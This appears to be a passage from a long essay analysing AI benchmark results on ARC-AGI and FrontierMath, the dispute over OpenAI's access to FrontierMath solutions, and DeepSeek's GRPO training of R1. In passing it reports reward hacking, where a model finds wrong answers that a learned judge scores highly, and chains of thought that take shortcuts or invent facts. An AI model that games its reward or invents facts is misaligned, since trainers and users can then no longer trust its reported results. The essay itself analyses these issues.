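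ARC Prize explained the contrast by arguing that reasoning training had taught o1 to reuse patterns of reasoning, whereas earlier models had reused answers. This helps on contest mathematics, where the patterns recur. ARC Prize expected models like o1 to keep struggling with problems that need a new line of reasoning.

The full o1 scored higher when it reasoned longer. It averaged 7,000 tokens per task at low effort, 13,000 at medium and 22,000 at high, and its score rose from 20.5% to 35%. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list in which Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, credited o1 Pro, a more expensive version, with about 50%. The list mixes public and semi-private scores, however, and Chollet and colleagues give o1 Pro only 23.3% on the semi-private set at low effort.

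### Systems built for the puzzles

People who designed systems specifically for ARC-AGI got far higher scores, in some cases with the same language models. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 short programs for each puzzle. His system ran every program on the example grids and chose its answers based on whether the programs reproduced the example outputs. It scored 43% on the semi-private set, where GPT-4o alone scored 5%. Greenblatt also varied the number of programs and found the same log-linear pattern that OpenAI later showed for o1 on AIME.

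Jeremy Berman, a start-up founder, did something similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how his system kept the programs that did best on the examples, asked Claude for variations on them and repeated the cycle, generating up to 500 programs per task. It scored 53.6%, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

A joint team from MIT and Cornell used test-time training instead. This method briefly retrains a model on a puzzle's examples before it answers that puzzle, usually after creating more examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours. The team had also trained its model on 400,000 synthetic puzzles, and scored 47.5%.

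Test-time training was prominent in ARC Prize's 2024 contest too. The best score on the private set rose from 20% in the first contest, in 2020, to 33% four years later, and then to 55.5% during the 2024 contest (ARC Prize, 2024). The MindsAI team achieved that score but kept its code secret, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
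| Winner of the 2020 contest | – | 17% | 20% |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | – |
| MIT and Cornell | 62.8% | 47.5% | – |
| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | – |
| The ARChitects | – | 56% | 53.5% |
| MindsAI | – | – | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of contest entries | – | – | 81% |

Two of these systems have both a semi-private and a private score, and in each case the two scores differ by no more than three points. This gives some support for comparing o3-preview's semi-private score with the private scores of contest entries. Including public scores in the comparison is riskier, since the MIT and Cornell system scored 15 points lower when it was tested off the public set.

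The 81% in the last row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which mentions it only in passing, as the score of a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries. It probably overstates what any one team could have achieved. Contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks since 2020, and each score revealed a little about the hidden puzzles. Simple methods can also solve many of these tasks. In 2020, the winner scored 20%, but between them the entries solved 49 of the 100 tasks, mostly through brute-force search over programs.

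In December 2024, the previous best score to compare with o3-preview's was therefore 5%, 35%, 55.5% or 81%, depending on how one classified the system.

### The test of o3-preview

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on the semi-private and public evaluation sets, at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level. Outside commentators inferred that the system then submitted the most common answer, as in cons@64.

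| Attempts per task | Semi-private | Public | Tokens per semi-private task | Cost per semi-private task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

A score of 75.7% on 100 tasks has a sampling error of about four points, so luck does not explain a lead of roughly 20 points over the best systems built for the puzzles. The 12-point gap between the cheaper and the more expensive run is less certain.

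The dollar figures are hypothetical, because nobody could buy o3-preview, and the token counts are a firmer measure. ARC Prize currently prices o3-preview's tokens at $80 per million, the rate for o3-pro, a premium version of o3 that OpenAI sold later. In its January 2025 analysis, ARC Prize gave $20 and $3,400 per task for the two compute levels, while Chollet and colleagues gave $200 and $20,000. On the day of the announcement, ARC Prize had published no price for the expensive runs. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied the cost of the cheaper public run by 172, the stated ratio of compute, and got $1.1 million for the 400 public tasks.

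At all of these prices, o3-preview cost more per task than the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. ARC Prize also limits spending on its public leaderboard to $10,000, so only the cheaper run qualified. The expensive run on the semi-private set comes to $456,000 at the o3-pro rate.

Whether o3-preview matched human accuracy depends on which people it is compared with. It scored 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks, well above the 64.2% that LeGris and Vong found for ordinary participants on the same tasks. But two people who checked the private set for Chollet solved 97% and 98% of it. o3-preview also failed some puzzles that most people would find easy. In one that Willison describes, the solver only has to draw lines between pairs of blue squares and colour blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

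### Fifty-seven years of progress, or one

AI Impacts' yardstick of years of earlier progress gives wildly different answers here. From GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI's conventional models gained 5 points in four years, or 1.25 points a year. From GPT-4o to the cheaper o3-preview run is a gain of 70.7 points:

70.7 / 1.25 ≈ 57 years of progress

The whole gain came within about seven months, which put o3-preview roughly 56 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump is ten years.

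The old rate was so low that a gain of 12.5 points is enough to reach that threshold. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already seven years ahead of the GPT series, and o1-preview, which solved four more puzzles than Claude, was another three years ahead. The measure is too sensitive to small differences in score to be taken literally.

The rate is low partly because it is measured in percentages so close to zero. Knoop lists GPT-4 at 2% in 2023, and the rise from 2% to GPT-4o's 5% is 0.9 logits in 14 months, or about 0.8 a year. From 5% to 75.7% is 4.1 logits, which at that rate is about five years of progress rather than 57. Five years is still a lot, but the estimate depends on a difference of three puzzles between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

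Against the contest, the jump nearly vanishes. The best private score rose by 22.5 points in 2024, from 33% to 55.5%, and o3-preview's cheaper run was 20.2 points above that:

20.2 / 22.5 ≈ 0.9 years of progress

Even this estimate may overstate o3-preview's jump, because it spreads the contest's gain over a full year when the contest ran for only about five months. The jump equals four or five months of progress at the contest's pace, but about six years at the pace of the preceding four years, when the best contest score rose by 13 points.

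The figure of 57 years assumes that o3-preview was the next in a line of general-purpose models that ARC Prize had tested in the same way, but the tests differed. GPT-4o's 5% came from a single attempt with a standard prompt, whereas o3-preview was first trained on puzzles of the same type and then made six long attempts at each one.

The one-year figure depends on grouping o3-preview with the contest entries, which also trained on ARC puzzles and used much of their compute at test time. That grouping is also questionable, because the contest entries could only solve ARC puzzles, while OpenAI announced records for o3 in programming and research-level mathematics on the same day as its ARC result. The entries had tighter budgets than o3-preview, too, though this may have mattered less than one would expect. ARC Prize found that its public leaderboard, which allowed about 1,000 times as much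 compute, progressed at nearly the same pace as the contest that year.

The second comparison seems more accurate about the score, and the first about what was new in the model. On either view, the slow trend on ARC-AGI-1 had ended before December. Chollet and colleagues attribute the contest's gains to systems that adapt to each puzzle at test time, and they put o3-preview's result in the same category. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark, likewise treats 2024 as a "phase transition" in which scores improved more in six months than in the previous five years. The advance in o3-preview was that a general-purpose model could adapt to each puzzle without a specialist writing the search procedure around it.

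### Chollet's explanation and its critics

Chollet's assessment mattered because he had long argued that larger language models would not solve his puzzles. Writing for ARC Prize, he called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and told readers to update all their intuitions about AI.

Chollet argued that training fills an ordinary language model with millions of small programs, and that a prompt retrieves one and applies it. In his view, this works whenever a suitable program is already there, but it fails on ARC-AGI because every puzzle has its own rule. The solver must combine familiar pieces, such as counting objects or reflecting a shape, into a program it has never used. He held that GPT-style models could not do this at any size and that o3 could.

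Chollet then suggested how o3 might do this, making clear that he was speculating because OpenAI had not disclosed the method. In his account, o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, each describing a series of steps that might solve the puzzle. A second model judges which chains look promising, and o3 abandons the poor ones and extends the good ones, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores possible moves in a board game. The chain o3 finally selects is the new program. Chollet thought this would explain why o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle.

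Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in Interconnects that the token counts pointed to something simpler. Dividing the totals for the 100 semi-private tasks by the number of attempts gives almost the same length in both runs:

33.5 million / (100 × 6) ≈ 56,000 tokens per attempt

5.7 billion / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 56,000 tokens per attempt

So the tens of millions of tokens came from repeating the attempt a thousand times. A chain of 56,000 tokens is about two and a half times what o1 used per task at high effort, but one model can write it from start to finish. Lambert concluded that o3 was probably o1's method scaled up, perhaps with a larger underlying model, and that a vote over many attempts accounted for the rest. The arithmetic removes the main reason for assuming that o3 searched within each attempt, though it does not rule out some search. Lambert noted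 that OpenAI employees also described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning.

If Lambert is right, Chollet's observation still holds, but his explanation is doubtful. ARC Prize had said in September that models like o1 would struggle with this kind of problem. In December, a scaled-up o1 solved three quarters of the puzzles, which suggests that the barrier was less fundamental than ARC Prize had thought.

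Greenblatt's and Berman's results raise a similar doubt. Chollet wrote that nobody could have got o3's scores by giving GPT-4 more compute. That may be strictly true, but Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, and Berman raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 14% to 53.6%, by generating hundreds or thousands of programs and checking them against the examples. The conventional models could evidently produce many of the right ideas but lacked a way to find and test them. Greenblatt and Berman supplied one by hand, and reasoning training may have supplied one in o3.

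Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has built her own variant of the benchmark, published *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* the day after the announcement. o3-preview had been trained on puzzles of this kind and had used an enormous amount of computation, whereas Chollet had designed ARC for solvers that needed little or no such training and used little computation. Mitchell asked whether o3-preview had still grasped the puzzles' abstract concepts or had found the answers by some narrower method.

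She recalled a neural network that played the video game Breakout at a very high level but did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Its high scores had not depended on any concept of a paddle. She proposed checking whether o3 was different by testing it on variations of puzzles it had solved and on the same concepts outside coloured grids. She also thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions.

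A year later, the contest's organisers were more guarded. Their report on the next contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that AI systems' reasoning remains "fundamentally constrained by knowledge coverage", unlike that of humans. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that o3 had overcome the basic limitation of language models.

### Practice on the training set

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the 400 public training tasks. The rules allow this, and contest entrants prepared much more intensively. OpenAI employees added that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had not separately fine-tuned the final model on them.

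Practice of this kind can't have revealed the answers to the semi-private tasks, because each puzzle has its own rule. But it could have taught the model how the grids are written as text and which kinds of transformation Chollet tends to use. A person who has done 300 puzzles of one type will usually do better on the next hundred. To the extent that this practice helped, the comparison with GPT-4o and o1 is unfair, because ARC Prize tested those as general models with no reported preparation like this.

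When ARC Prize published the result, it had not tested a version of the model trained without the 300 tasks, which would have been the obvious control. The closest substitute is the o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025.

### The released o3

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December, o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released o3 could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It had less test-time compute available than o3-preview. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, though the model had probably seen some of the puzzles, which have been public for years.

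On the semi-private set, o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so a complete run would have scored between 53% and 60%.

The 23-point drop from o3-preview's 75.7% does not measure how much practising on the training set helped, because the two models differ in too many other ways. Less compute could explain much of the drop, since o3-preview made at least six attempts per puzzle. The drop does show that the December scores did not reflect the performance of a product anyone could use.

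At high effort, the released o3 might have come closer to o3-preview's scores. When ARC Prize tested it at that setting, the model usually timed out or failed to respond, and it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. Of these, 82% were correct, which is similar to o3-preview's result, but the 37 tasks were disproportionately easy. Answers that arrived early were more often right than those that took longer, and models with less compute also tended to fail the missing tasks. About 30 of the answers were correct, so the score on the full set could have been anything from 30%, if o3 had failed all the missing tasks, to 93%, if it had solved them all. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard, along with the high-effort run of o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, which answered 29 tasks and got 89% of them right.

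The medium score is the better evidence on the trend. It comes from a commercial model that was not trained directly on the puzzles, so it can be compared with o1's 31% at the same setting. The score rose 22 points, or 0.9 logits, in the four months between the two releases. Other reasoning models from early 2025 scored lower on the semi-private set: 15.8% for DeepSeek's R1, 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with a limited reasoning budget, 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, and about 42% for o4-mini at medium effort.

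Whether o3 broke the trend again depends on the yardstick. The released o3 scored 48 points above GPT-4o, equal to 38 years of progress at the GPT series' rate of 1.25 points a year. But it made no advance on the contest results, because its 53% was slightly below the 55.5% that MindsAI had reached five months earlier. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, so a commercial model passed o3-preview's best result within a year of the announcement.

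## December 2024 to June 2026: o3 on research-level mathematics

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, it claimed a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of them. OpenAI said it had used "aggressive test-time compute settings". Four months later, Epoch AI tested the released o3, which scored about 10%.

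### The December chart

OpenAI presented the result as a bar chart, which The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reproduces. The chart shows o3 at 25.2% and the previous best score at 2.0%. The full o1 was already on sale, so either it had scored no better than 2% or nobody had tested it.

The blue bar had a darker lower part that ended at 10% or less, and OpenAI did not explain the two shades. The essay *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* guessed that they were the same two settings as on the ARC puzzles, with 6 attempts per problem for the dark part and about 1,000 for the light part. If that was roughly right, o3-preview got 25% only by using far more compute on each problem than anyone had used on the earlier models.

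The 25.2% figure does not match a whole number of correct answers on the November 2024 version of FrontierMath, which had 180 problems. A score of 45 correct would give 25.0%, and 46 would give 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set of problems.

### What a quarter of the problems means

Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath problems into tiers of difficulty. The mix of tiers changed when the benchmark grew, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

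| Tier | Approximate level | November 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undergraduate | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | Graduate | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | Research | 25% | 40% |

A model could therefore have scored 25% in December by solving every undergraduate problem and nothing else. The label for Tier 3 also overstates its difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the top of Tier 3 as an exploratory problem suitable for an advanced graduate student, and counts only Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, as research-level.

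*LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes a rough breakdown that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, gave soon after the announcement. Of the problems that Epoch AI had seen models solve, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. If o3-preview's correct answers split the same way, it solved about 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3. Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from shortcuts rather than real understanding.

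The tiers combine three ratings: how much mathematics a solver must already know (background), how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas (creativity), and how many hours the remaining calculation would take (execution). A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, so a problem that is hard mainly because of the background it requires may be easy for the model.

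According to the summary in Best of AI's *Can AI do maths yet?* (2024), the 25% score surprised Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had thought that AI was at undergraduate level or below. *Article Weekly, Issue 52* (bossm0n5t3r, 2024) recounts that he then learned that a quarter of the problems were supposedly at the level of undergraduate courses or the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which made the score harder to interpret. Buzzard also objected that FrontierMath gives credit only for final answers, whereas research mathematicians mostly prove theorems. In a discussion on the forum of the Lean community (2025), whose members write computer-checked proofs, he repeated the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that guessing the right number can be much easier than proving that it is right.

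In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) found this happening in practice. OpenAI had sent Epoch AI 29 complete chains of thought from its own FrontierMath run of o3-mini, a smaller model it released in January 2025, and fourteen mathematicians read them. In one chain, the model found a pattern, applied it without trying to prove it, and got the correct answer. A substantial minority of the 13 chains that ended correctly skipped steps in this way, but in more than half of them the model solved the problem as its author had intended. About three quarters of the 29 chains contained invented or misremembered facts. The mathematicians agreed that the model had extensive knowledge, and many thought it was short of new ideas. One suggested that an olympiad problem for 14-year-olds might be harder for AI than counting the points on a complicated curve over a large finite field.

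Glazer's own expectations changed too. The day after the announcement, he predicted that a model with 25% on FrontierMath would "crush the IMO" and easily win a gold medal. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former IMO silver medallist, reports this prediction and describes the medallist's experience with o3-mini, which had an even higher claimed FrontierMath score. To his knowledge, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem, and it did about as well as Hungary's best eighth-grader on a national competition.

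One problem o3-mini failed to solve was whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while making exactly one jump of every positive integer length. It can. One can build the route step by step, each time adding the smallest number and the smallest jump length still missing, with detours to very large numbers in between. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved the problem that month, but o3-mini kept getting even the yes-or-no answer wrong. The tests were informal, with a few attempts per problem in the ordinary chat interface, so they show what users could get from the model rather than what OpenAI could.

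Epoch AI later used a competition at MIT to measure human performance on the benchmark. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and all the teams together solved 35%. The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results to match and estimated the human baseline at between 30% and 50%.

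That range is probably too high. The same reweighting would give o4-mini 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark. Scaling the human results down by the same factor gives about 15% to 27%. OpenAI's 25% is near the top of that range, and the released o3's 10% is below it. The participants had little time and worked partly outside their fields, so the range is weak evidence of what a specialist could do with a few days.

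### Who had the answers

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and most people learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3, when Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

Epoch AI later published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the problems. Epoch AI may test any developer's model and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked before FrontierMath's launch in November 2024 and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It accepted that it should have told its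 contributors more, since the agreement had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

Because OpenAI had the solutions, it could mark o3-preview's answers itself. This was not improper, but no outsider could confirm the score. OpenAI could also have trained the model on the problems. According to The Decoder, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the two organisations had a verbal agreement against this. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it kept to the agreement, and a ban on training may not cover other uses of the problems. For example, if a developer tests several versions of a model or several prompts on the same problems and reports the best score, that score will be somewhat too high even if the model never trained on the problems.

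Wholesale memorisation seems unlikely, however. Epoch AI tested the released models on 290 problems, and OpenAI had the solutions to at least 240 of them. A model that had learned those answers could have reproduced them without much reasoning, but o3 scored only about 10%. o3-preview's score at the lower setting was no higher. Glazer said he believed OpenAI's report, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

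The 50-problem holdout set was still unfinished when Epoch AI published the terms. In March 2025, a FrontierMath contributor commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that no holdout results seemed to be public, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published any for o3 since. A much lower score on the holdout problems than on the others would have been a warning sign, though a sample that small would reveal only a large difference. Epoch AI withheld a larger share of Tier 4, keeping the solutions to 20 of its 48 test problems from OpenAI, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

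### Epoch AI's own tests

Epoch AI published its result for the released o3 on 18 April 2025. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprinted news report, noted that this result matched the lower score on OpenAI's December chart.

o3-mini had already produced a similar discrepancy. OpenAI (2025) reported that the model, at high reasoning effort and with a tool for running Python programs, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of Tier 3. It called these numbers provisional. Epoch AI got 11%.

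| Model | OpenAI, lower score | OpenAI, higher score | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10% or less (o3-preview) | 25.2% (o3-preview) | about 10% (released o3) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% or less | over 32% | 11% |

These gaps are far too large to be chance, since the sampling error is about three points with 180 problems and two points with 290. For both models, Epoch AI's result is close to OpenAI's lower score. Glazer wrote that the public had no way to get the higher performance out of o3-mini.

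### Why the scores differ

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's scores may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its attempts), allowed more test-time compute, or tested on different problems. For o3, the model had also changed. OpenAI's explanation was that it had tuned the released version for speed, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

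The change in the problem set can account for only a small part of the gap. OpenAI's December score was probably on the 180 problems of the November version, of which 75% were in Tiers 1 and 2. In the version Epoch AI used, about 60% were. Suppose that o3-preview had solved no Tier 3 problems at all, which would make the harder mix as costly as possible. It would then have solved 25.2 / 0.75 ≈ 34% of the easier problems, and its score on the new mix would have been

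0.60 × 34% ≈ 20%

That is a loss of five points out of a gap of fifteen. With Glazer's breakdown, the loss is three points. For o3-mini, which did almost as well on Tier 3 as on the rest, it is about one point out of twenty-one. These estimates assume the new problems in each tier were no harder than the old ones.

Access to Python cannot be the whole explanation either, because Epoch AI's scaffold also lets the model write and run programs. However, the scaffold limits each run to 30 seconds, and OpenAI may have allowed longer runs.

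The difference between o3-preview and the released o3 may have mattered, but a gap this large can arise even when the model is the same. OpenAI published the 32% for o3-mini in the post that released the model, though one commenter suspected that it had used a stronger internal version there too. Even if it had, the December chart shows two scores for o3-preview, one of at most 10% and one of 25.2%, and presumably only the settings changed between them.

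That leaves compute and the scaffold as the most likely main causes. Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million tokens per problem, so in April the models had only about 100,000. That is less than a third of what o3-preview used per ARC puzzle even in its cheaper run. Glazer, who had read the chains of thought from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini, described them as extremely long. The model used the extra length to challenge its own reasoning, find errors and backtrack until it settled on a solution.

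Repeated attempts also raise scores, but only up to a point. o3-mini scored 20% when OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports 32 runs of the later and stronger GPT-5, which suggest that it would solve less than half of the problems however many times the test was repeated.

### Errors in the benchmark

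All these scores come from a test with many faulty problems. One of the public examples was meaningless as written, because a set in its definition was probably infinite. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes finding this error in about five minutes, after the problem had been online for four months. Several models correctly solved another public example as stated, but were marked down against the answer key because the statement was wrong.

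In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released version 2 on 12 June, after people had checked the flags, and the final share was 42%. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5, which left 295. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, which left 43.

Scores rose on the corrected set, but the order of the models stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which cites Epoch AI's announcement. Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm's blog, concluded that the old answer key must often have rejected correct answers. This seems plausible, though Epoch AI's larger token budget may also have contributed to the rise wherever the older score dated from before November 2025.

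Epoch AI retested a selection of notable models on version 2, but there appear to be no published scores for GPT-4o, o1 or o3. The jump from them therefore can't be recalculated directly. A crude bound is possible if we assume that errors were spread evenly and that no model could get credit for a faulty problem. Of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1 to 3, 172 were sound, so each old score would be divided by 0.573:

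| | Original score | Share of sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 2% | 3.5% |
| Released o3, Epoch AI | 10% | 17% |
| o3-preview, OpenAI | 25.2% | 44% |

This correction would increase the gain to the released o3 from 8 to 14 percentage points, but only from 1.7 to 1.8 logits, because it multiplies all three scores by the same factor and they are mostly low. The real correction is probably smaller, since some faulty problems may still have had a usable answer. The errors made models look weaker than they were, but they are unlikely to have caused the jump.

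### How much of the jump survives

The gains below use the original scores and start from 2%.

| Model and tester | Score | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, OpenAI | 25.2% | 23 | 2.8 |
| Released o3, Epoch AI | 10% | 8 | 1.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort, Epoch AI | 11% | 9 | 1.8 |
| o4-mini, medium effort, Epoch AI | 19% | 17 | 2.4 |

The released o3 achieved about a third of the 23-point gain claimed in December. But o4-mini, released the same day, did better, scoring 19% in Epoch AI's test. A publicly available model had therefore achieved 17 of the 23 points by April 2025, less than half a year after FrontierMath's launch. The December claim was a fairly good guide to what commercial models would soon do, but a poor guide to the released o3.

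The starting score of 2% is less certain than the later scores. On 180 problems, it is three or four correct answers, and if the best earlier model's true rate was 1%, the gain to the released o3 is 2.4 logits instead of 1.7. Epoch AI also used different code for its first tests in 2024, so some of the rise may come from a better set-up. The larger share of Tier 3 problems in 2025, by contrast, makes the newer models look slightly worse.

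The rise from 2% to 19% on FrontierMath within months is large, but it can't be compared with the earlier trend because the scores from before o3 all date from the benchmark's launch and give no yearly rate. AIME has the same limitation.

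## November 2024 to July 2025: other developers match o1

Four months after OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did as well as o1 on AIME. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and published its training method. By the end of March 2025, a Google model had passed o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Who followed, and with what scores

DeepSeek was the first to present a model as a match for o1-preview, announcing R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview the same month, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December. DeepSeek's full R1 and Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, came out on the same day in January 2025.

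| Date | Model | Developer | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 44.6%* | 73.3%* | 135.8 |
| 20 Nov 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | – | – | – |
| Nov 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50.0%* | 65.2%* or 54.5% | – |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 79.2%* | 75.7%* | 142.7 |
| Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 60.0% | – | 136.2 |
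| 20 Jan 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 79.8%* | 71.5%* or 72% | 139.7 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 77.5%* | – | – |
| 17 Feb 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | – | – | 139.1 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | – | – | 141.8 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | – | 84% | 144.6 |

An asterisk marks a developer's own score. DeepSeek's scores for R1, and its lower GPQA score for QwQ, come from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Moonshot's figure appears in a review, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025). Google published no scores for Flash Thinking, so for *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) typed the 30 problems from the two 2024 AIME papers into its web page by hand. Epoch AI measured 72% for R1 and 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*.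 The index scores also come from Epoch AI, and Flash Thinking's is for a version from January 2025.

The two GPQA scores for QwQ differ by almost eleven points, about the same gap as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's and Epoch AI's scores for R1 are within a point of each other. R1's lead over o1 on AIME was less than a fifth of a problem, so the two models were level on that exam. DeepSeek copied o1's score from OpenAI's reports because it found o1 hard to access from mainland China.

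Epoch AI's practice exams in the AIME format show a much wider gap. R1 scored 53%, give or take 8 points, compared with 73% for o1. The 20-point difference is two and a half times the stated error on R1's score, so it is probably real. The gap may be wider because the 2024 AIME problems had been public for almost a year when R1 appeared, and some may have been in its training data. Or R1 may have been a somewhat weaker model that happened to do well on one exam. It is therefore fair to say that R1 matched o1 on AIME 2024, but not on contest mathematics in general.

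### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published enough detail for others to try its method. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions. In a first experiment, called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to this base model without showing it any worked solutions.

DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers, but gave no advice on how to reason. The model wrote a group of attempts at each training question, and a program graded them. For example, one of DeepSeek's sample problems reduces to finding the positive integer n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The answer is 12, because 20,736 + 289 = 145². An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 12 and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. Attempts also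 earned a reward for using the markers correctly. For programming problems, the grading program ran the model's code against test cases.

DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge answers because the model tends to find wrong answers that such a judge scores highly. Relying on automatic checking limited the training data. The mathematics set had 26,000 problems but no proofs, since a program cannot easily mark a proof.

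The next step turns the rewards into changes to the model. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from its own earlier work on mathematics. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If the G attempts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

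Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones count most. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If six are right, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to maximise

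J(θ) = average of (1/G) · Σ_i [ min( ρ_i·A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i ) − β·D_i ]

where the average runs over questions and groups, and

ρ_i = probability of attempt i under the new model / its probability under the old model

The sum rises when the new model makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The "clip" term limits how far one update can go. If ε is 0.2, for instance, raising a good attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit. The last term penalizes the new model for drifting from a reference copy. In this term, D_i = x − ln x − 1, where x is the attempt's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the new model. D_i is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

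The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's test on MATH with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its default settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

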